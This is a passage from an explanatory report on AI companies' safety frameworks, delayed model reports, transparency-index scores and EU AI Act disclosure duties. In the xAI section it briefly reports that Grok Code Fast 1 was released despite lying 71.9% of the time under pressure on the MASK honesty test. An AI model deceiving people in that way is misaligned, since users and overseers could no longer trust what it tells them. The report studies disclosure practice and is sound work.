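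| A draft by March 2025 and a finished framework in August | xAI |
| A related document that METR does not count as a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Some of the nine may have been a few days late, since METR's report dates from March. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, so the deadline probably had more effect on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2025 METR still counted the same twelve frameworks, including those of Magic and Nvidia. Of the seven original signatories without a finished framework in March, only xAI had produced one by then.

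The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the documents' contents and was harsher. On 19 February it reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully met the commitment. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarizes the group's results as six companies that fully complied, four that partly did and six that fell short.

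The Midas Project counted Meta among the ten failures even though it had published a framework, so publishing something on time was not enough to pass. METR's comparison also supports a stricter reading. Of the ten original signatories with a framework or draft in March, eight set conditions for halting deployment and only six for halting development, although all ten had promised to halt both in the extreme case.

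It is also hard to check whether a company has followed its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies left themselves so much discretion that regulators could verify little. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study suggests that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

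### The release cases

The deadline concerned frameworks. Most of the public arguments in 2025 were about reports on particular models.

| Release or document | Promise that applied | Delay | Company's explanation | Who objected | What the company then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | White House, Seoul | About three weeks | None reported | Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser | Published a system card |
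| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Doubtful, given the exceptions | No system card | "Not a frontier model" | Reporters questioned the omission | Kept to its decision |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | White House, G7, Seoul | 22 days for a model card, about three months for a fuller report | "Forthcoming"; "experimental" | Bankston, other experts, 60 British lawmakers | Published both reports, then confirmed outside testing |
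| xAI's safety framework | Seoul | Six months | None reported | The Midas Project | Published it in August 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Seoul | Six weeks | None | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | Published a model card in August 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | White House, Seoul | None reported, but the card was thin | None reported | AI safety researchers | No fuller report mentioned in the coverage |
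| Zhipu AI's safety framework | Seoul | At least ten months | None reported | The Midas Project, in its review of all signatories | Still had no framework in December 2025 |

### OpenAI

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in early February 2025. The system card came out about three weeks later, and Nolan and Kahn report no explanation for the delay. The card included OpenAI's finding, quoted by METR, that without safeguards such models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The safeguards may have been adequate, but outsiders had no card to judge them by during those three weeks.

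OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and declined to publish a safety report for it because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Those models came out the same week with a system card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) noted that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety tests had found some risks, though below the company's limit. Without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

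It probably had not. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that even the stronger models stayed below the "High" threshold in all three danger categories the company tracked. But a model that is weaker on most tests can still be better at one dangerous task, which is partly why developers test each model.

OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same week. It dropped persuasion from the categories it tests before release, and Kahn and Nolan report that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released one. Some experts were alarmed, while others praised the company for explaining its process. The Seoul text allows such changes if the company gives its reasons publicly, so a company can weaken its policy and still meet the expectation of disclosure.

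OpenAI did not use the GPT-4.1 exemption for every modest update. In November 2025 it published the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* for a new version of GPT-5 whose safeguards were largely unchanged.

### Google

Google's explanations changed over the weeks. The dates up to 3 April come partly from a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a campaign document by PauseAI.

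- **25 March 2025:** Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone for free and claimed that it led common benchmarks. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release "experimental".
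- **16 April:** Google published a six-page card.
- **Late June:** A longer report appeared.
- **29 August:** Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments.

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that experts found too little in the card to judge the model's risks. Bankston suggested two explanations for the missing results: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had decided to withhold the results until the model left its preview stage. Google's statement of 2 April, if true, counts against the first explanation, while the card supports the second. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that it would publish a detailed technical report once it had made the 2.5 series generally available, and that it would publish its tests for dangerous capabilities separately.

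The difference between a preview and a general release matters to Google's engineers, who may still change the model during a preview, but much less to people worried about misuse, because anyone could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

The lawmakers came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defense secretary, according to TIME. Their letter, which PauseAI UK (2025) organized and published, relied on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain how outsiders take part in testing. In April, Fortune had asked Google whether the British or American government had tested the model, and Google had not answered. Five months later, Google said that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, and that it was keeping its commitments, Nolan reported. In the statement she quoted, Google did not say whether the institute tested the model before or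 after its release.

A similar argument came up in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode in Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had run further tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Deep Think users had been running Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. That is plausible, but Google had said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

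### xAI

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft, which Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, describes as largely placeholders. It set out procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. xAI gave itself until 10 May to finish, and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a finished framework or a safety report. That month, the Future of Life Institute urged xAI in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to improve its draft framework and publish test results in future model cards. xAI published the framework on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline, along with a Grok 4 model card. The wording of the *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is hardly firmer than the draft's, and it still describes procedures that the company "may utilize".

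xAI made one firm commitment, which was not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. She argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model works as an agent. Outsiders could catch the discrepancy only because xAI had published both the threshold and the model's score.

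### Meta and Zhipu AI

Meta published its framework before Google's troubles began and released a model card for Llama 4 in April. The card drew complaints that it contained too little, and Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and general as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta did better than Google on timing, but readers learned about as little from its card.

Zhipu AI is the clearest Chinese case of an unmet Seoul commitment because it signed at the summit. DeepSeek, which is better known abroad, did not sign. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke at the summit of "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", but by December 2025 the company had not published a framework. The Midas Project's press release named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short but did not mention Zhipu.

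### Excuses, definitions and silence

By calling the report "forthcoming", Google conceded that one was due, and it later published the promised documents. Google accepted the duty again in August when it insisted that it was keeping its commitments.

Definitions can narrow a commitment without changing its wording. Some were part of the commitment from the start, and others were added later. OpenAI's "not a frontier model" exemption rests on an original definition, since both the White House pledge and the Seoul text cover only the most capable models. But companies now sell many models at once, and if only the best one needs a report, a company can skip reports for the cheaper models that most of its customers use.

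The label "experimental" has no such basis, since neither text exempts models still in development. Google was claiming at the same time that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the field. If critics had accepted the label, any company could have avoided a report by keeping a model in preview. Google's plan to publish one full report per model family would also narrow what companies are expected to report. Bankston pointed out that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model, and these might no longer get their own reports. xAI also defined its terms late when it exempted coding models from a limit it had written itself only a week earlier.

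A company's silence is harder to interpret. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a Grok 4 report, but it published a model card six weeks after the launch. Hendrycks defended the company by saying that it had run tests. He did not argue that tests were unnecessary or that the public had no claim to the results. Zhipu produced no framework and gave no reason, which could mean that it felt no obligation or only that it gave the work a low priority.

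In 2025, these companies all avoided saying openly that developers owe the public no safety information. In 2023, Sutskever had openly rejected the expectation that developers explain how they build their models, so companies were willing to take such positions publicly when they held them.

### Ordinary delay and vague promises

A more charitable explanation for these cases is that system cards take time to write, launch dates move, and the staff who run the tests may be busy with the next model. Critics may also have thought the companies had promised more than they actually had.

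The critics went beyond the text of the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for reporting on a release. A company could also satisfy the words "how, if at all" by saying that no outsiders had taken part. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, to publish reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests, none of which the commitments required.

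Workload is also a reasonable explanation for the Deep Research delay and part of the Gemini delay. Three weeks is not long, and both companies eventually published their reports. A report on a preview can also go out of date quickly.

This explanation works less well elsewhere. Google told Fortune that it had completed its tests before release, so it should have been able to publish at least a summary of the results that day. It had found time to prepare benchmark comparisons. Naming an outside tester takes almost no work. Vague promises can't explain why xAI missed its self-imposed deadline of 10 May, or why Zhipu missed a clear deadline.

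Even where critics overstated what companies had promised in Seoul, their complaints show that they expected a report on launch day, because leading developers usually published one then. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared AI models with cars and planes, which nobody would bring to market before checking that they were safe. Her argument is good evidence of a disclosure norm because it would apply equally to a company that had signed nothing.

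### The five tests in 2025

Ten of the sixteen signatories had a safety framework by the end of the year, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all eventually published safety information about their main models. Disclosure is common among the most important developers but less so outside the United States, although G42 and Naver published frameworks and the American company IBM did not.

Reports were often late in these cases, but the cases are not a fair sample because they attracted attention when something had gone wrong. OpenAI released its card for o3 and o4-mini at launch, and it drew no such attention. Incomplete reports were probably a greater problem than late ones, since Meta's card and Google's first one left out much of what experts wanted to know.

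Companies mostly answered complaints with excuses or definitions, apparently recognizing the expectation but wanting to meet it with little effort. The criticism came from a wider group than in 2023, when it came mainly from researchers and rivals. Sixty lawmakers are more serious critics, even though they signed at the request of PauseAI's members. But the commitments carried no penalty, and the critics did not focus on the worst offenders. British politicians could expect an answer from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and had published more than xAI. Zhipu, which had published no framework, received little criticism.

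The expectation to publish safety reports was weakest when it conflicted with a launch. Google and xAI each released a model that they were promoting as the best available without waiting for its report. xAI also missed both voluntary deadlines for a finished safety framework, but it met the legal one. It updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the law. The work was easier by then because the company could adapt its August text.

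## 2023 to 2025: what the transparency scores measured

xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers tell the public about their models. Only Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did as badly. IBM scored 95, although METR doesn't count anything it has published as a safety framework. The index covers much more than safety: its questions range from training data and electricity use to who uses a model and what for. The choice of questions matters a great deal. Mamirov and colleagues, who asked different ones the same year, gave xAI about 80%.

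*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first of three editions published by a team from Stanford and several other universities. In it, the team said it wanted a way to judge whether developers become more or less transparent over time. The average score rose steeply in the second edition and fell steeply in the third, but much of that movement came from changes in the companies scored, the questions asked and the evidence used.

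### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. The team scores each company on a single flagship model. Of the current indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labor and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

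In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked each company to report on every indicator, and they then publish the reports. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025. For six others, the researchers compiled the reports from websites, model cards and papers, with help from an AI agent that often found material the researchers had missed.

Two researchers score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft scores and can correct them or disclose more. Companies revised their answers on an average of about 19 indicators and gained nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company that puts in the effort can therefore raise its score considerably, though the public also learns something new when it does.

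The first indicator measures whether a developer discloses how it acquires data for its model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes as evidence the Claude 4 system card, where Anthropic wrote that it trained the model on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. Anthropic received the point for disclosing these methods.

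To earn the point for a later indicator, a company must name its five largest sources of licensed data. The phrase "non-public data from third parties" doesn't identify any source, and only IBM earned the point. Anthropic earned three of the twelve points for data acquisition, none of the five for the data's properties (such as its size and languages), and none of the nine for computing power.

A company that doesn't have a figure can usually still get the point by naming the party that does. This is fair to a small developer that rents its computers and can't measure their electricity use, but it also means a company can score high without disclosing much about its model.

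### The three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

The average score in 2025 was 40.69, which the team gives as 40 in some places and 41 in others. Three companies scored far above it: IBM, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Most of the best-known developers scored between 26 and 46. In a year, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral fell from 55 to 18.

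Companies revealed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for information about how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 31% for how they acquired data. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Companies scored much higher on release practices and acceptable-use rules, averaging 69% on each. They have practical reasons to publish acceptable-use rules, which help protect them if a customer misuses the model.

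Four companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the other nine averaged 29. An ordinary chatbot user can do little with a list of data sources, but Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks.

That explanation is plausible, but the sample is tiny and Amazon scored only 39, less than Google. All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. The three other companies that wrote their own (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged about 36, so reporting method doesn't explain the whole gap. However, one developer that declined to take part told the team that this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

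### Why the averages are not like for like

The 21-point rise between 2023 and 2024 came largely from the new way of gathering evidence. The 100 indicators stayed the same, but companies could now earn points by including unpublished facts in their reports. They did this for 16.6 indicators on average, and AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha earned about half their points this way. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presents the results as evidence that greater transparency is feasible, which seems right. The results are weaker evidence that developers had come to see transparency as a duty, since the companies disclosed these facts only when researchers asked for them one by one.

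In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and adapted the rest from old ones, often with a stricter standard. For example, in earlier editions a company could get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The group of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The five developers that had left since 2024 had averaged in the low to middle 60s, judging from the published scores. This turnover would have lowered the average sharply even if no company had changed its behavior.

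The average score of the nine companies that appear in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The overall average therefore can't by itself support the title of Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

However, seven of the nine scored lower. IBM and Writer rose by 31 and 16 points, which pulled up the group's average and showed that a high score was still possible with the new questions.

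### What can still be compared

Six companies have been in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | About 53 | 43 |

(AI21's score for 2024 is a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives its later fall only as less than 10 points.)

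The order has nearly reversed since 2023, when Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in this group. They now rank last and second to last. Stricter questions could easily explain the small falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but not why Meta lost 29 points when Amazon lost two. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so the method of gathering evidence doesn't explain its drop either. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, with a list of the kinds of content the model should avoid, but published neither for Llama 4.

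Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. The company did become less open about its flagship model, but some of the fall may reflect its refusal to write a report in 2025. The team also scored a different sort of model that year. Anyone could download Mistral 7B, the flagship in 2024, while Mistral Medium 3 is available only through the company's service.

The clearest evidence of decline is that companies stopped disclosing specific facts, since this doesn't depend on how the team worded its questions or chose its companies. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. It also stopped reporting computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI had previously named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computers but no longer named a provider. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used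 but not how many.

In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the team contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Zhipu AI, which also failed to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, didn't reply. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Companies that declined faced little consequence, because the team left most of them out instead of giving them a low score.

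The December 2025 edition is still the latest listed on the index's website. Wan and colleagues published the same study in a journal in 2026. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The team expects this to raise scores, and the next edition should help show whether it does.

### A safety index with a different aim

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on six subjects, including information sharing. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so readers can't work out which facts produced a grade.

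The information sharing section has ten indicators. Two measure whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how the model should behave. Three cover the G7 reports, the EU code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Others cover incident reports, lobbying on safety laws, and whether the company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. None of the ten concerns training data or computing power.

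A company gets a better grade if it answers the Future of Life Institute's own survey and if it has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither has much to do with telling the public about a model, so the grade partly measures how far a company shares the institute's view of AI. The best grade in this section slipped from A- in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to B+, but with so few graders and no fixed weights, the drop could easily be noise.

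Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began. Mistral, which came last overall, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It was referring to its open models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because outsiders can test a downloaded model however they like. But they can't learn from the download what tests Mistral ran before release, and the model that scored 18 on the transparency index wasn't open.

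### Open about risks, closed about data

Eight companies appear in the latest editions of both indexes. The three middle columns show the share of points each company earned on those subjects in the 2025 transparency index.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Data acquisition | Computing power | Risks | Information sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | B+ |
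| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 11% | 0% | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | D |

OpenAI and DeepSeek are three points apart on the transparency index, but the safety reviewers give OpenAI a B- and DeepSeek a D-. DeepSeek disclosed its training hardware and training time. OpenAI disclosed nothing about computing power, but it published its risk test results when it released the model and named the outside evaluators it had hired. A typical system card earns points for risks and safeguards and almost none for data, so a company can publish hundreds of pages without revealing how it built the model.

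Companies have strong reasons to publish some risk results but withhold details of their data sources and computing power. A list of data sources can serve as evidence in a copyright suit, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Details of computing power may help competitors. Risk results can also create legal trouble, but a leading developer that publishes none now attracts the sort of criticism Google and xAI received in 2025.

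Wan and colleagues think that how much to disclose is mostly up to the company, since IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model while others in the same market earned none. Their evidence also suggests that this argument is weaker for companies with larger models. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million for its own. The companies that use the most computing power, by outside estimates, disclose the least about it. IBM has shown that full disclosure is possible for a small model, but it probably gave up less by disclosing than OpenAI or Google would.

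Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results when they released the models. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although OpenAI had checked for this in GPT-4's exam results in 2023.

The companies' explanations also differ from the excuses they gave for late safety reports. When asked about computing power, Google said the risk of exposing trade secrets outweighed the benefit of publishing the numbers. In its answers, Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Both companies were claiming a right to keep these facts to themselves, rather than promising to publish later or claiming an exception for one model. In 2025, very few of their critics asked them to give up that right.

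## 2024 to 2026: the EU duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. If regulators ask, developers such as Google and Anthropic must tell them how much computing power they used to train a model, though they can decline to tell researchers. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, about which most had disclosed little.

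The *General FAQ* from the European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This is a rule of thumb, so the rules may exempt a narrow model above the threshold or cover a versatile one below it. The rules apply to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based. They can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it sells or affects people's rights in the EU.

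### Who receives what

The text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives developers four main duties.

| Duty | Contents | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Design, training process, data, test results, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the data | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
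| Copyright policy | How the developer follows EU copyright law, including how it respects opt-outs | None named |
| Summary of training content | A "sufficiently detailed" account of the data, on an official template | The public |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. Regulators receive the technical documentation only if they ask for it, so a developer could keep it up to date for years without showing it to anyone.

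Annex XII, which lists the information developers must give downstream companies, leaves out computing power and energy use. It includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, which OpenAI refused to publish for GPT-4. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so a developer may argue that a customer isn't entitled to a particular figure. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential.

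A company that adapts someone else's model usually takes on none of these duties. The Commission counts it as a developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to prepare the first two documents, because outsiders can already inspect the model. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model without charge, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because downloading the model doesn't reveal what they trained it on.

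### Models with systemic risk

The open-source exemption does not apply to models that the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". These models are as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

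A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Officials can therefore learn of a powerful model before its developer announces it. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the extra duties. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The Act does not require them to publish any of this, so a company could satisfy Article 55 without releasing a system card.

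### Deadlines and fines

The duties arrived in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** They began to apply to newly released models.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** Developers must bring models released before August 2025 into line.

For the first year, developers of new models had a legal duty that the Commission could not yet enforce. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 53.

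The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

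In extreme cases the Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This makes it a potential gatekeeper, as the medical journals were for clinical trials. But the journals routinely refused papers, whereas the Commission would have to build a case against each company.

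### The Code of Practice

Article 53 doesn't specify how thoroughly developers should test a model or what an incident report should contain. Independent experts filled in many of these details in a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the rest must use other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the code's three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

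The transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two sets of documentation. The form marks each field as information for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The acceptable-use policy, for example, goes to downstream companies as well as officials, but only officials can ask for the energy used in training. The code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form, but they don't have to.

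Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies previously chose which risks to cover, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list three months earlier.

For each model, the developer also sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, though a developer acting in good faith can get up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version. The White House and Seoul pledges had no such deadline, so Google could argue that its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro weren't late. A company that signed the code can't make that argument to the AI Office, but the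 public doesn't receive the Model Report and can't see whether it was late.

The code also defines "without undue delay" in days. A developer has two days to send a first report if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report.

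Little of this has to be made public. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets. Each developer initially decides what it must publish. Many of these companies already publish frameworks and system cards, so the clause probably matters most if one of them stops.

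### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several firms had joined in the meantime, and others had disappeared from the list, including Accexible, which still headed it in April 2026. It is unclear whether the missing firms withdrew or the Commission removed them because they don't build general-purpose models.

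Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. Meta still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Its choice may seem surprising, since it had just released Grok 4 without a safety report, but the safety chapter mostly involves confidential reports to officials. Google signed the whole code, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned against requirements that would expose trade secrets. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

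Signing also had practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission had also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi also reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatures are weaker evidence of a disclosure norm than they look, because a company that thought it owed the public nothing might still have signed to make its dealings with the Commission easier.

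### The training-content summary

The European Commission released the template for the public summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and its model and gives the types and approximate size of its training data. In the second, it describes the sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' conversations, synthetic data (generated by other AI models) and any other sources. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

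Some answers can be very rough. For the amount of text, the form offers only three ranges, which are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer that licenses data has to disclose that it does so and what type of content the licenses cover, but not who the licensors are. For websites it scraped itself, it has to describe its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), when it collected the data and what kinds of sites it scraped. It also has to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

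A developer that keeps training a model after release must update its public summary of the training data every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025).

Two answers show how differently developers can treat the form. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that makes a Polish model called Bielik, used an optional comments field to name specific sources in its data, including Polish and EU legal and administrative websites and the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages. In a similar document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information." This doesn't answer the question and could be written about almost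 any model.

### The first five summaries

Both examples come from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). They searched for every published summary in January 2026 and found four, plus the Microsoft document, which follows much of the template but doesn't claim to be the legal summary. They scored each one on up to 242 points, giving more weight to important fields. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether readers can find and understand it.

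| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

(The overall transparency scores are one to six points below a plain average of the section scores, which is how the study describes calculating them. The ranking is the same either way.)

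The high grades show that a small team can fill in the form properly, but a rights-holder might still learn little from the result. Bria trained its image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little, and its summary scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. The researchers also graded the documents without inspecting the training data, so a tidy but false summary could have scored well. Microsoft's low grades don't mean that it broke the law, because it released Phi-4 in December 2024 and no summary is due until August 2027.

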